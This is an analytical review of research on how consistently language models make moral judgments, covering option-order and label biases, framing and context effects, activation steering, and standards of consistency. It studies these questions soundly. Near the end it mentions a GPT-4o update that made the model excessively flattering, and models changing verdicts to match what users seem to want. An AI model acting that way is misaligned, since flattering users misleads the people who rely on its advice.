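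### Counterbalancing and averaging

Researchers can avoid mistaking the effects of position and labels for preferences by counterbalancing, which means presenting each option equally often in every position and under every label. Zhou, Guo and colleagues used three swaps in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* that also show which kind of bias a model has. Suppose the original question lists "A. Assist" and then "B. Refuse". The table shows whether three imaginary respondents would still choose the same act after each swap.

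| Swap | New list | Has a firm view | Always picks B | Always picks the last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only | A. Refuse, B. Assist | Same act | Other act | Other act |
| Letters only | B. Assist, A. Refuse | Same act | Other act | Same act |
| Whole lines | B. Refuse, A. Assist | Same act | Same act | Other act |

If researchers made only one of the last two swaps, one of the biased respondents would look perfectly consistent. In scenarios with no clear answer, Llama 2 13B, which tended to pick B, scored almost 80 points higher on one of these swaps than on the other. The 12 older models that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged 60.7% consistency in such scenarios and 84.8% in those with a clear answer. Answering at random would produce about 50%.

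Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can reverse or randomise the options and change the labels automatically. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that telling the models that the order and labels were random did not reduce order or label bias. They tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 with questions about similarity rather than morality.

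After counterbalancing, researchers usually average over the formats, which cancels out opposite biases but can hide inconsistency. For example, *The Generation Gap* (2024) averages scores from eight prompts for each of 249 World Values Survey questions. The prompts led to inconsistent answers on 56.3% of the questions, and on about a fifth of them, no single answer came up in half or more of the prompts. If a model answers 1 on a ten-point scale in four formats and 9 in the other four, its average of 5 looks like a moderate opinion that it never expressed.

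*Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* put questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, to 43 models. The order and labels of the options governed the answers, with a bias towards the letter A, for example. When the researchers randomised the options to adjust for this, the answers moved towards an even spread. The questions ask about a household's circumstances, which a model does not have, so the result does not show that models lack preferences about moral questions. Huang recommends reporting the variation between formats beside any average, so that readers can tell a consistently moderate answer from opposite answers that average out.

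### Newer models and reasoning

In Huang's 2026 tests on moral dilemmas, response format still affected newer models' answers. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one bias whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Some of these biases may be false positives, because Huang estimated about a dozen per combination without correcting for multiple comparisons, but the largest were far too large to be due to chance. The newest models were not consistently the least biased.

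The direction of the order effect also varied among models. When the answers were yes and no, the two Gemini models favoured the option printed first, while the Claude models with a sizeable order effect favoured the last. Using other labels could reverse which position a model favoured. The recency effect that Rupprecht and colleagues found in all nine of their models therefore does not hold for language models in general.

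Huang describes how a format bias interacts with a preference using the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where p is the probability of choosing one of two acts. θ is the model's preference for that act, measured separately with rating scales from many differently worded questions, and runs from −1 to 1. The bias m counts in favour of the act in one format (+) and against it in the other (−). A smaller s means that the model's choices are more decisive. If m is 0.3 and s is 0.2, a model with a slight preference of 0.1 chooses the act 88% of the time in one format and 27% in the other. With a strong preference of 0.8, the figures are 99.6% and 92%. The same bias thus produces a shift of 61 points in the first case and 7 in the second. This may be why Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent about humans and pets than about men and women.

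Rating scales produced steadier results than yes-or-no questions. Huang asked for ratings in 24 formats, which varied the wording, the length of the scale and which end meant approval. After allowing for chance, the typical variation between formats was 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1, while biases in yes-or-no questions reached 0.9. Rupprecht and colleagues found that answers were less robust on longer scales, but they counted only exact matches, which become less likely as the number of options grows.

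Reasoning reduced some of these effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias towards incidental answer words fell from 0.38 to about zero, and similar biases nearly disappeared in most of the other models tested with reasoning. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the hidden bias towards an affirmative verdict roughly halved, to 0.22, at the highest reasoning setting tested. The overall yes-no bias barely changed, so a researcher who measured only that would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

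Asking a model for its reasoning also changes the question format. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* compares direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on World Values Survey questions, in three languages and with data from five countries. Asking for reasoning significantly affected how closely the models' values seemed to match people's, and so did sampling answers instead of always taking the most likely one. Even when a model's answers agreed well with people's on average, its answers to different questions were not necessarily related to each other in the way people's are.

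## When a change of context should change the judgment

Learning that a patient has withdrawn consent to an operation gives people a reason to change their moral judgment of it, but relabelling an option from "Case 1" to "(A)" does not. A change to a question is morally irrelevant if it leaves every reason for and against each answer as it was. Such changes should not affect a judgment because, as Demaree-Cotton explains, someone who judges that turning the trolley is wrong is committed to the same judgment about every case with no morally relevant difference, such as the same story told in a Scottish accent.

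Comparing two versions of a text shows what changed, but whether the change matters is a moral question, even when the answer is as obvious as it is for the accent. Demaree-Cotton notes that what counts as a frame therefore depends on assumptions about moral relevance. A strict utilitarian, for example, would say that the switch and footbridge cases differ only in irrelevant details, so it is inconsistent to flip the switch but refuse to push. People who object to using someone as a means would disagree. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of experiments on people, assumes for brevity that each of its factors is obviously irrelevant, which is safe for some changes but controversial for others.

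### A new label, a new agent and one's own child

A change of font or option label clearly shouldn't change a moral judgment, because neither matters in any serious moral theory. If relabeling the options changes the answers more than repeating the question does, the respondent is making a mistake.

Replacing a named agent with "you" is harder to classify. Demaree-Cotton lists four effects of this change, from experiments by Nadelhoffer and Feltz and by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich. Two involve the switch case, and two involve a story in which a traveller called Jim can save a group of captives by shooting one of them.

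| Judgment | Agent is "you" | Agent has a name |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one to save five is permissible (switch, Nadelhoffer and Feltz) | 65% | 90% |
| Killing one to save five is permissible (switch, Tobia and colleagues) | 89% | 64% |
| The agent must shoot one captive (non-philosophers) | 19% | 53% |
| The agent must shoot one captive (philosophers) | 36% | 9% |

According to Demaree-Cotton, Sinnott-Armstrong counts who performs an act as morally irrelevant, along with the order in which cases are presented and the choice between equivalent wordings. This view draws support from the old principle that whatever is right for one person is right for anyone else in the same circumstances. If John may turn the trolley, for example, the reader may too.

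Demaree-Cotton doubts that readers imagine the same circumstances for John as for themselves, because they know themselves better. This could affect what they assume about the agent's motives, chances of carrying out the act, and ability to cope afterwards, all of which can matter morally. She can therefore accept the principle and still deny that the experiments showed anyone breaking it.

The table doesn't settle the dispute. In both pairs of rows, the same change moved answers in opposite directions. Demaree-Cotton's explanation allows for this, since different groups may assume different things about themselves, but it doesn't predict which way each group will move. A better test would describe John's strength, motives and later feelings in detail, or ask participants to imagine that John is exactly like them. If the difference then disappeared, missing information probably caused it.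 If it remained, participants would seem to be judging themselves and John by different standards. Her wider argument doesn't depend on the outcome, because leaving out these four effects would raise her 80% estimate only to 81%.

The word "you" is also more ambiguous in a prompt than in a questionnaire. It could mean the AI system, which cannot physically push anyone, or a person the model is supposed to play. Changing "John" to "you" may therefore alter the facts more for a model than for a human participant.

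Replacing a stranger with one's own child changes a fact, but people disagree about how much that fact should count. Many think parents have special duties to their children, while a strict impartialist thinks every life counts equally. The decision-maker's role complicates the question further. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* includes a dilemma in which a hospital director must decide whether to take their own son off a ventilator to save five patients. Someone could reasonably think that parents may favour their own children, except when they are acting as hospital directors.

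Test designers cannot mark either answer wrong without taking a side, but they can check whether a respondent applies the same rule to everyone. For example, they can ask whether a stranger may also break the law for the stranger's own child. A respondent who says that only they may do this is inconsistent, whichever view they hold.

### Consequences, suffering and family ties

Sauter and Schirmer measured how 22 models respond to changes of this kind. They used 302 of the hard scenarios written by Scherrer and colleagues, each offering a choice between an act that breaks a moral rule and one that does not. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each scenario, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In one original scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. The table shows how the variations change this scenario, and how much each kind of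 variation raised the share of answers that broke the rule. The averages for models come from the 108 scenarios with all three variations, and those for people come from a survey on 20 scenarios.

| Variation | Change to the hostage scenario | Average shift, models | Average shift, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | about 10 points | 8.3 points |
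| Emotional | The hostages scream in terror and plead for help | about 6 points | 10.5 points |
| Relational | The hostages are "your family" | about 5 points | 12.2 points |

In the original scenarios, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. The variations moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist variation had the largest effect on most models, though not on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that initially kept strictly to the rule shifted about as much as the others. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer open-weight models shifted more. The most recent models tested date from 2025.

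Random variation does not explain these results. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely close to undecided in the original scenarios, yet they often reversed their verdicts under emotional or consequentialist variations. Sauter and Schirmer also tested two models with reasoning turned on, which made little difference. The largest change was in Qwen3-8B, whose consequentialist shift fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

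It is less clear that the models were right to change their judgments. Sauter and Schirmer describe all three variations as morally relevant, but they instructed GPT-4o to change how prominent a consideration was while keeping the core outcomes the same. Killing the leader would already save the hostages in the original scenario, so mentioning that it would prevent "innocent deaths" is partly a reminder, although the further crimes are new. Most readers would also assume that kidnapped people are frightened. A respondent who had considered all this the first time would have little reason to change their answer. The relational variation is the only one of the three that clearly introduces a new fact.

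The consequentialist and emotional variations also lengthen the average scenario from 36 words to 46 and 49 respectively, and the added text always favours breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not control for irrelevant changes. A control could add an equally long sentence about the colour of the gang's van. If that also changed the answers, part of the measured sensitivity to context would be sensitivity to extra text.

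### Turning the sensitivity up and down

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control how strongly a model responds to context. They recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed the original and altered scenarios, and averaged the differences to get a direction for each kind of variation. Adding this direction to the model's activity while it processed an altered scenario made it more likely to break the rule, and subtracting the direction made it less likely. The model's scores on general tests fell by about 1 to 3 points.

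They conclude that this method controls sensitivity to context, but their results also fit a simpler explanation, that it changes the model's general willingness to break rules. Each unit of the added direction raised rule-breaking by 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points in the altered scenarios and by 2.0 to 2.8 points in the original scenarios, which lacked the added context. If a company applied the method to every conversation, rule-breaking would change by about the same amount in both versions, and the gap between them would hardly change. The model would not get any better at recognising when the context justifies breaking a rule.

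### The same verdict with different shifts

The human survey had 132 participants. Each saw only one version of each scenario, so the results show net shifts across participants. All three variations moved people towards breaking the rule, as they did the models, but the relational one had the largest average effect on people.

Sauter and Schirmer also asked whether the models that agreed with people on the original scenarios shifted on the same scenarios as people did. They classified each original verdict as favoring breaking the rule, favoring keeping it or showing no clear preference. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, on 65% of the scenarios, while OpenHermes 2.5, a small open-weight model, agreed on 35%. But OpenHermes matched people's shifts better on the consequentialist and emotional variations, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.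 GPT-4.1 agreed with people on half of the original scenarios, but its correlation for consequentialist shifts was −0.12.

Two people who give the same answer may disagree once the context changes, because they may have had different reasons. Suppose one person refuses to kill the gang leader because killing is illegal, and another refuses because the rescue might fail. If the hostages are their families, the first may decide that family matters more than the law. The second may still refuse, because the rescue is no more likely to succeed. A test that used only the original scenario would not reveal this difference.

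The survey is too small to show which models' judgments shift with context as people's do. The 132 people were spread over four versions, so each version of a scenario received about 33 answers, and the measured shift for a single scenario has a standard error of roughly 11 points. The shifts that Sauter and Schirmer measured in people had a standard deviation of 11 to 16 points across scenarios, so much of the apparent difference between scenarios may be noise. Even a model that responded exactly as the public does would correlate weakly with such data. Sauter and Schirmer report 66 correlations, of which only six are statistically significant on their own, and chance would produce about three.

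The order of the three human effects in the survey is also uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily: 5 to 19 points for the relational variation, 4 to 18 for the emotional one and 4 to 13 for the consequentialist one. About 86% of the participants had a European cultural background and 71% were under 35. They were instructed to follow their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family ties over calculation.

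In a few scenarios, people and models differed much more than the averages suggest. In one, the choice is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Adding information about the harm a ban would prevent changed people's judgments moderately, but some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. In another, soldiers have orders to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three variations of this scenario changed people's judgments a lot but hardly affected the models' judgments. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training models to follow instructions may make an order inside a story unusually hard for them to override. They also warn against treating people's responses as the correct ones, since favouring one's own group can be a bias.

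### Changing too easily and not changing enough

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to test for both kinds of failure. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where co-author Joshua May works, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable as part of a surprise party, while telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference. The paper recommends building each test question so that researchers can substitute many such details, some relevant and some not.

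The table gives an example of each possible result.

| | The judgment changes | The judgment stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The change is irrelevant** | Failure: Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences reverse when Oh and Demberg change the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" | Success: a model condemns the same lie on Monday and on Tuesday |
| **The change is relevant enough to alter the verdict** | Success: a model condemns a lie to a spouse but accepts one that hides a surprise party | Failure: a model recommends taking a patient off a ventilator to save five lives, and also to spare five people a painful but harmless illness |

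A low number of changed answers is therefore a poor target. Suppose that researchers give a model 100 pairs of questions that differ in an irrelevant detail and 100 pairs where the difference should reverse the verdict. A model that changes its answer in 10 of the first set and 90 of the second makes 20 mistakes. A model that always recommends inaction may never change its answer, in which case it makes 100 mistakes, but counting changes would rate it as perfectly consistent. Researchers need to report the two rates separately, because a model that changed half of its answers in each set would also make 100 mistakes, but 50 of them would be changes it should not have made.

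Many changes fall between the two rows. A new fact can be relevant but too weak to reverse a verdict. For example, a person who thinks killing is almost never justified can keep the same answer when the hostages become their family. For these changes, measuring how far the model's probability or its rating on a scale shifts is more informative than counting reversals. Even then, researchers can usually say only which way the answer should move, not how far.

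*Beyond Verdicts*, a review of 69 papers by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, argues for assessing whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent rather than whether they match a supposed ground truth. Paired questions suit this approach because researchers can show that a label should not affect a verdict on abortion without deciding which verdict is right. The lower row of the table requires more agreement, because researchers must decide both that a fact matters and how it should change the verdict. Haas and colleagues point out that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so the same change may belong in different rows in different settings. They suggest that an international effort may be needed to develop tests for particular cultures.

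Some observers think the best models already notice what matters in a moral problem. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current systems as probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and encourages doubters to bring a moral problem to a capable model with reasoning turned on. A good answer to one problem is evidence that a model can identify relevant considerations, but it takes at least one more conversation to find out whether the answer would stay the same after a trivial change to the question.

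The wording of test questions can also make relevant facts too easy to find. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for relying on scenarios that already highlight their moral features. Sauter and Schirmer's scenarios have this problem, because each is a few sentences long and nearly every detail bears on the choice. A harder version could put the hostages' relationship to the respondent in a long police report, among details about vehicles, times and weather. A model that changed its answer with the relationship but not with the weather would have had to work out which detail mattered.

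## What standard of consistency an AI system should meet

Paired questions can measure how often a model changes its answer without a reason and how often it ignores a good reason to change it, but not how high either rate may be before people should stop relying on the model. Setting that limit requires a standard, which people often leave unstated when they argue about whether models have stable values. At least four standards are possible. A model could be required to be as consistent as people (parity), give the same verdict on all equivalent cases (invariance), keep its errors below a limit (a reliability threshold), or vary its answers only in ways that suit its purpose (usefulness).

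### Parity with people

The case for parity has three premises:

1. People often reverse their value judgments when nothing relevant has changed.
2. Other people still credit them with values and take their advice.
3. A respondent that is at least as consistent as people deserves the same treatment.

If all three are true, a model has to be no less consistent than people, and it does not have to be more consistent.

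The argument works well against a double standard. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed 14% of their verdicts within about a week, and nobody concludes that they had no values, so the same reversal rate can't prove that a model has none. But showing that a model may have values doesn't show that its answers are good enough to act on.

People tolerate inconsistency in each other because they can't retrain each other, not because they endorse it, and they try to reduce it where the stakes are high. Courts follow precedent, and many countries have sentencing guidelines, partly so that similar offenders get similar sentences. Someone who thinks a model need only be as consistent as people can reply that users without access to a careful adviser would otherwise ask a friend or nobody, so withholding a model as consistent as the friend would not improve the advice they get. This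 is a good reason to let people use such a model, but not a reason for its developer to stop improving it at the human level. Comparing the model with experts would not necessarily set a higher standard, since the order of presentation affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

A second objection is that one model can replace many human advisers, whose individual differences would largely cancel out. Suppose that an irrelevant change in wording makes the average human adviser 5 percentage points more likely to recommend an operation, with a standard deviation of 20 points between advisers. Across a thousand advisers, the average shift will almost certainly lie between 3 and 7 points. If one model replaced them all, its shift could easily be 25 points, or 15 in the other direction, even if its sensitivity to wording were a random draw from the same distribution. That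 shift would apply in every conversation. The model might be no more easily swayed than the human adviser a patient might have seen, but its effect on patients as a group would be far less predictable.

Random variation in a model's answers cancels out over many conversations, as it does among people. The scale at which models are used is therefore a reason to limit shifts in one direction more strictly, but not chance reversals. In Cheung and colleagues' experiment with everyday dilemmas, shifts in one direction were at least twice as large in models as in people. A small change in a company's prompt can also reverse nearly all of a saturated model's answers at once.

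The usual reply is that a shared fault is easier to repair, because a developer can correct a model for all its users with one update, which nobody can do for a thousand advisers. But somebody has to look for the fault, and users are unlikely to find it themselves because each of them sees only one wording and one answer.

Parity with people also doesn't account for who chooses the wording, and why. Advertisers and pollsters exploit people's sensitivity to wording too, but with a model they can test thousands of versions in private and then use the most effective one on everybody who relies on it. A company that builds a medical assistant on another firm's model writes the system prompt, which its customers usually never see. Users can also steer a model by asking repeatedly. If a model approves of a dubious plan in 20% of replies, someone who asks in five new conversations has a 67% chance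 (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one approval. A person can also ask different friends until one agrees, but friends remember the question and talk to each other. To meet this objection, a defender of parity would have to compare how far the most effective wording moves people and the model. The average effect of a few ordinary wordings doesn't measure this.

### The same verdict on equivalent cases

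The invariance standard requires a model to give equivalent cases the same verdict, regardless of how consistent people are. If two descriptions differ in no morally relevant respect, the same verdict is right for both, so a respondent who gives opposite verdicts is wrong about one of them. Developers can find such errors without knowing which verdict is right, and they should remove the ones they can.

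Demaree-Cotton points out that opposite verdicts on two versions of a case conflict only because of a commitment to judge relevantly similar cases alike; they do not strictly contradict each other. It is unclear whether a language model can commit itself to anything, but a hospital that uses one to draft recommendations for its patients has this commitment, and so does a person who repeats a model's advice as their own. The standard also doesn't depend on moral facts. Demaree-Cotton notes, following Sinnott-Armstrong, that people who think moral judgments are neither true nor false can still find it unacceptable to judge relevantly similar cases differently.

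One objection is that a model can easily be consistent without judging well. A model that always recommends inaction treats equivalent cases alike, and so does one that gives foreigners' lives less weight under every wording. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, warns against confusing consistency with reliability, since a person can be consistently wrong. Training a model to be consistent can also add errors. If training makes a model always give its more common answer, a model that was right in 60% of its replies will be right every time, but one that was right in 40% will be wrong every time.

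Supporters of invariance can accept these objections and say they meant invariance as a minimum standard. Tests that change relevant details of a case would detect the model that always recommends inaction, and someone would have to judge separately whether a stable value is a good one. This reply succeeds, but supporters who make it can no longer claim that invariance is enough by itself.

Ties are a harder problem because they undermine the first step. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors may pick either programme in the disease problem, so it would not be an error to pick the sure programme on Monday and the gamble on Tuesday. But a model that calls the sure programme clearly better in one version and clearly worse in the other has misreported a tie. A series of permissible choices can also be unfair as a whole. If a model breaks ties between equally sick patients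 in favour of whoever comes first in the prompt, and the hospital's lists are alphabetical, patients called Adams will do better than patients called Young. An invariance standard should therefore allow a model to report a tie or break it at random, but not to break it according to the wording.

### How much unreliability is too much

People tolerate some error in most sources of information, which suggests setting a limit on unreliability and not demanding perfect consistency. Philosophers have argued about such a limit for human moral intuitions. In 2008, Sinnott-Armstrong set out an argument that Demaree-Cotton reproduces in five steps:

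1. If our moral intuitions are unreliable in the circumstances where we form them, and we ought to know this, then they need support from other beliefs before we are justified in holding them.
2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. In many circumstances, moral intuitions are subject to framing effects.
4. We ought to know that they are.
5. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

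He argued against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral judgments without inferring them from anything else. As McDonald and colleagues explain, his conclusion is that people need to back up their moral judgments by inference, not that all such judgments are unjustified.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but thinks the next two leave out the size of the effect. Few philosophers require perfect reliability, since even eyesight is sometimes wrong. She therefore limits the second step to intuitions that framing is sufficiently likely to determine, and changes the third to the claim that this is true of moral intuitions in many circumstances. The amended argument depends on how likely framing is to change a judgment, and on how much error is acceptable. Sinnott-Armstrong declined to name an exact limit, but he treated a 45% chance of error as clearly too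 high. Demaree-Cotton estimated that about 80% of judgments would stay the same when the framing changed, and thought this probably good enough.

She also suggests why framing effects look more damaging than they are. If one frame can produce a yes and an equivalent frame a no, only one of the answers can be right. This would imply that the intuition is just 50% reliable only if the frames always produced those answers.

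When exactly one answer is right, each pair of opposite answers contains one error, and each matching pair contains none or two. If the reversal rate is r, the error rate is therefore between r/2 and 1 − r/2, so a reversal rate of 20% proves an error rate of at least 10%. Framing alone would prove an error rate of 45% only if 90% of judgments reversed. Even the highest reversal rate that Demaree-Cotton's data allow, which averages 69%, would prove an error rate of only about 35%. Andow likewise remarks that framing effects alone could never show intuitions to be wrong more than half the time. Sinnott-Armstrong's side needs either a stricter limit on acceptable error or evidence of other sources of error. McDonald and colleagues offer both, by arguing that framing is only one of many biases and that the acceptable level of unreliability depends on how serious a mistake would be.

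They give the example of moral disagreements that turn friends into enemies or divide a society. Demaree-Cotton concedes that important beliefs may have to meet a higher standard, but says that critics of intuition have to argue for one. The stakes can set the limit. Let C be the loss from a wrong answer, and c the loss from getting a second opinion that would catch the error. The second opinion is worth getting if the chance of error is above c/C. If C is 20 times c, a 5% chance of error is enough, and a reversal rate of 10% means that the chance of error is at least 5%.

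The direction of the errors may matter as well. Demaree-Cotton suggests that people might accept somewhat more unreliability if framing only made them reject permissible acts, never approve of wrong ones. One might excuse a model's preference for inaction on similar grounds, but not when inaction is itself wrong, as it would be if a model advised an employee to keep quiet about a dangerous product.

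Andow argues that even if people's verdicts are stable enough, framing is still a problem because it changes how strong their intuitions are. He imagines two people, John and Jane, who agree that it is wrong to claim benefits illegally and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly only about the first, and Jane only about the second, so they would probably design very different benefits systems. An irrelevant detail that changes the strength of people's intuitions can therefore change their conclusions without reversing any of their verdicts.

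Andow's evidence for this is mixed. He relies partly on five trolley cases that Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel gave to participants in different orders. The order shifted the average rating in four of the cases, with effects from d = 0.74 to 0.95. Both averages stayed on the same side of the midpoint in only one of those four, at 3.24 and 2.12 on a six-point scale. In the other three the average crossed the midpoint, so the order probably changed many participants' verdicts as well. But the argument does not need many cases. Andow points out that one influential paper with a slanted description could push everybody in a debate towards the same view. A model that many people consult could do the same by calling an act "clearly wrong" under one wording and "hard to defend" under another.

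His remedy is to rely only on the direction of intuitions, not their strength, although he doubts that philosophers can fully do this, because they may weigh intuitions without noticing. A program that reads only a model's yes or no can easily ignore their strength, but a person who reads several paragraphs of advice cannot.

### Whether the argument applies to a model

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument concerns what people may believe based on their own intuitions. A user who reads a model's answer relies on a source instead. Adapted to this case, the first step of the argument is that if a source is unreliable in some circumstances, and its users ought to know this, they need further support before believing it. This applies to thermometers as well as advisers, so it does not matter whether the model has beliefs.

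Demaree-Cotton's amended steps are easier to test in a model than in people, because researchers can repeatedly ask a model both versions of a question in new conversations and measure how often its answer reverses. They should measure this separately for each kind of question, since a model may be unreliable about trolley cases but reliable about whether to return a lost wallet. Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point about eyesight, which isn't unreliable in general just because people are bad at judging things seen from very far away.

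The requirement that users ought to know about the unreliability is less well supported. Most users have never seen a model answer the same question worded two ways, so a company that has run such tests is better placed to know and arguably has a duty to tell them.

It is also less clear what would count as further support for a model's answer. A reasoning model writes out an argument before its verdict, so its answers are not intuitions in the philosophers' sense. But the user still has to check that argument, which supports the verdict only if it would come out the same if the question were worded differently. Elkins and Chun found that models' reasoning sometimes contradicted their stated decision, and Lee and colleagues found that models became more inclined towards inaction when they had to argue against a tentative answer.

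### Whether fewer biases make a better adviser

The standards so far treat an irrelevant influence on a judgment as a defect. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question this in their *Nature Machine Intelligence* commentary, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. They argue that efforts to remove cognitive biases from models rest on two doubtful assumptions.

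Biases can do some good, because many of them come from mental shortcuts that lead people to satisfactory decisions in most situations. For example, a doctor who knows the alternatives may describe a treatment by its survival rate to give the patient some hope while they decide.

The other assumption is that a model without biases would be neutral. Dentella and colleagues describe a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians that could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction will keep going, and neither that nor reprogramming it to turn is neutral. To remove a bias, someone has to decide what the model should do instead. Whether a bias works well also depends on the situation and on the people involved, who differ in age, language and culture. Companies deploy the same models almost worldwide, so developers who adjust a bias spread a view of good decisions that not everybody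 shares. People already tend to trust automated tools too much, and a promise to remove bias may lead them to think the result is objective.

This suggests that a model's inconsistency matters only when it gets in the way of what people are using the model for. Since uses differ, no single reversal rate will suit them all.

But the doctor example does not support leaving a model sensitive to wording. The patient benefits because the doctor chooses the wording with the patient's interests in mind. When a user asks a model for advice, the model is in the patient's position, and the wording comes from a worried relative, a salesperson or chance. The wording may carry information, such as how anxious the user is, and the model can reasonably adjust its tone in response, but the wording does not affect how likely the treatment is to work.

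A model trained to be consistent would still reach some verdict, and Dentella and colleagues are right that it would not be neutral, but an inconsistent model's verdicts are not neutral either. If a model supports an operation under one wording and opposes it under another, a developer who leaves it alone lets whoever words the question decide the verdict. The developer can remove the inconsistency without judging which verdict is right, by penalising differences between its answers to the two wordings in training rather than rewarding either answer.

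Dentella and colleagues' argument is more convincing about the preference for inaction, which has a serious moral defence, than about a preference for the option labelled "B". They extend their reasoning to biases found only in models, including the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues measured, but they give no example of such a bias helping anyone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

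OpenAI publicly describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI therefore wants a model's answers to vary with some changes in context.

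Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI's models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. They may take a side when a user asks them to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A model that inferred from a question's wording which answer the user hoped for, and changed its verdict to match, would break this rule.

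OpenAI is wary of settling moral questions itself. In March 2026, it wrote that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec that applies similar caution to individual users. A model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully, but should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. A model could follow this advice by telling the user when a question looks different if it is reworded.

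*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it in training. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models can exercise good judgment in a wide range of new situations only if they generalise from broad principles rather than follow rules mechanically. Applying one principle in many situations is a kind of consistency, but it is harder to test than whether a model answers two wordings of a question the same way, because people can disagree about what the principle implies.

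None of these statements specifies a reversal rate or an acceptable effect of wording. They are also aims rather than measurements. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, contrary to OpenAI's specification. That one update changed the model's manner towards a very large number of users at once, as one would expect from the objection about scale.

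### One result and three uses

Whether a model is consistent enough depends heavily on what it is used for. In an invented but realistic example, researchers ask a model many yes-or-no moral questions, each in two versions, one mentioning survivors and the other deaths. The model's answer changes 14% of the time when they repeat the same version in a new conversation, and 30% of the time when they switch versions.

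The 16-point gap equals the average of the squared net shifts. A shift of 40 points on every question would produce that gap (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), but it would also make the model reverse its answer at least 24% of the time when asked again. The effect must therefore be uneven, with a shift of more than 50 points on some questions and little or none on others.

For simulating survey respondents, this may be a good result. If each simulated person should behave like one of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants, a retest reversal rate of 14% is about right. The 30% is not necessarily a fault either, because the typical net shift on the disease problem implies that at least about a quarter of people would answer its two versions differently. A model that ignored the wording could not predict how the public's reactions to two versions of a health campaign would differ. The researchers would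 still have to check that the model shifts on the same questions as people and in the same direction, starting with the shifts of more than 50 points. If the 30% came from swapping the labels A and B instead, the model would fail, because people have no well-known tendency to change their answers when the labels are swapped.

The result is poor for moral advice. For example, a brother and sister might have to decide whether their father should have a risky operation. The brother asks the model for advice in terms of their father's chance of surviving, and the sister asks in terms of his chance of dying. If their question is typical of the test, they will get opposite advice 30% of the time, compared with 14% if they typed the same words. If only one verdict is right, at least 15% of the model's answers are wrong. A second opinion is worth getting whenever a mistake would be more than about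 seven times as bad as the trouble of checking, as it surely would be here. One answer may be good enough for a question such as whether to skip a colleague's party. A developer could help by having the program ask the model both versions and tell the user when the answers differ.

Researchers who want to know what values training has produced can ask as often as they like. With 400 replies to each version, they can estimate the share of yes answers to within about 5 points, so the 14% matters little to them beyond the added computing time. More replies do not narrow the gap between the versions, however. If the model gives the same verdict in both, and still does so with new labels and unfamiliar details, the researchers have some evidence of a lasting preference. If the verdict reverses, they cannot say that the model favours or opposes the act, but they can report that it responds strongly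 to the mention of death, which is also a result of training.
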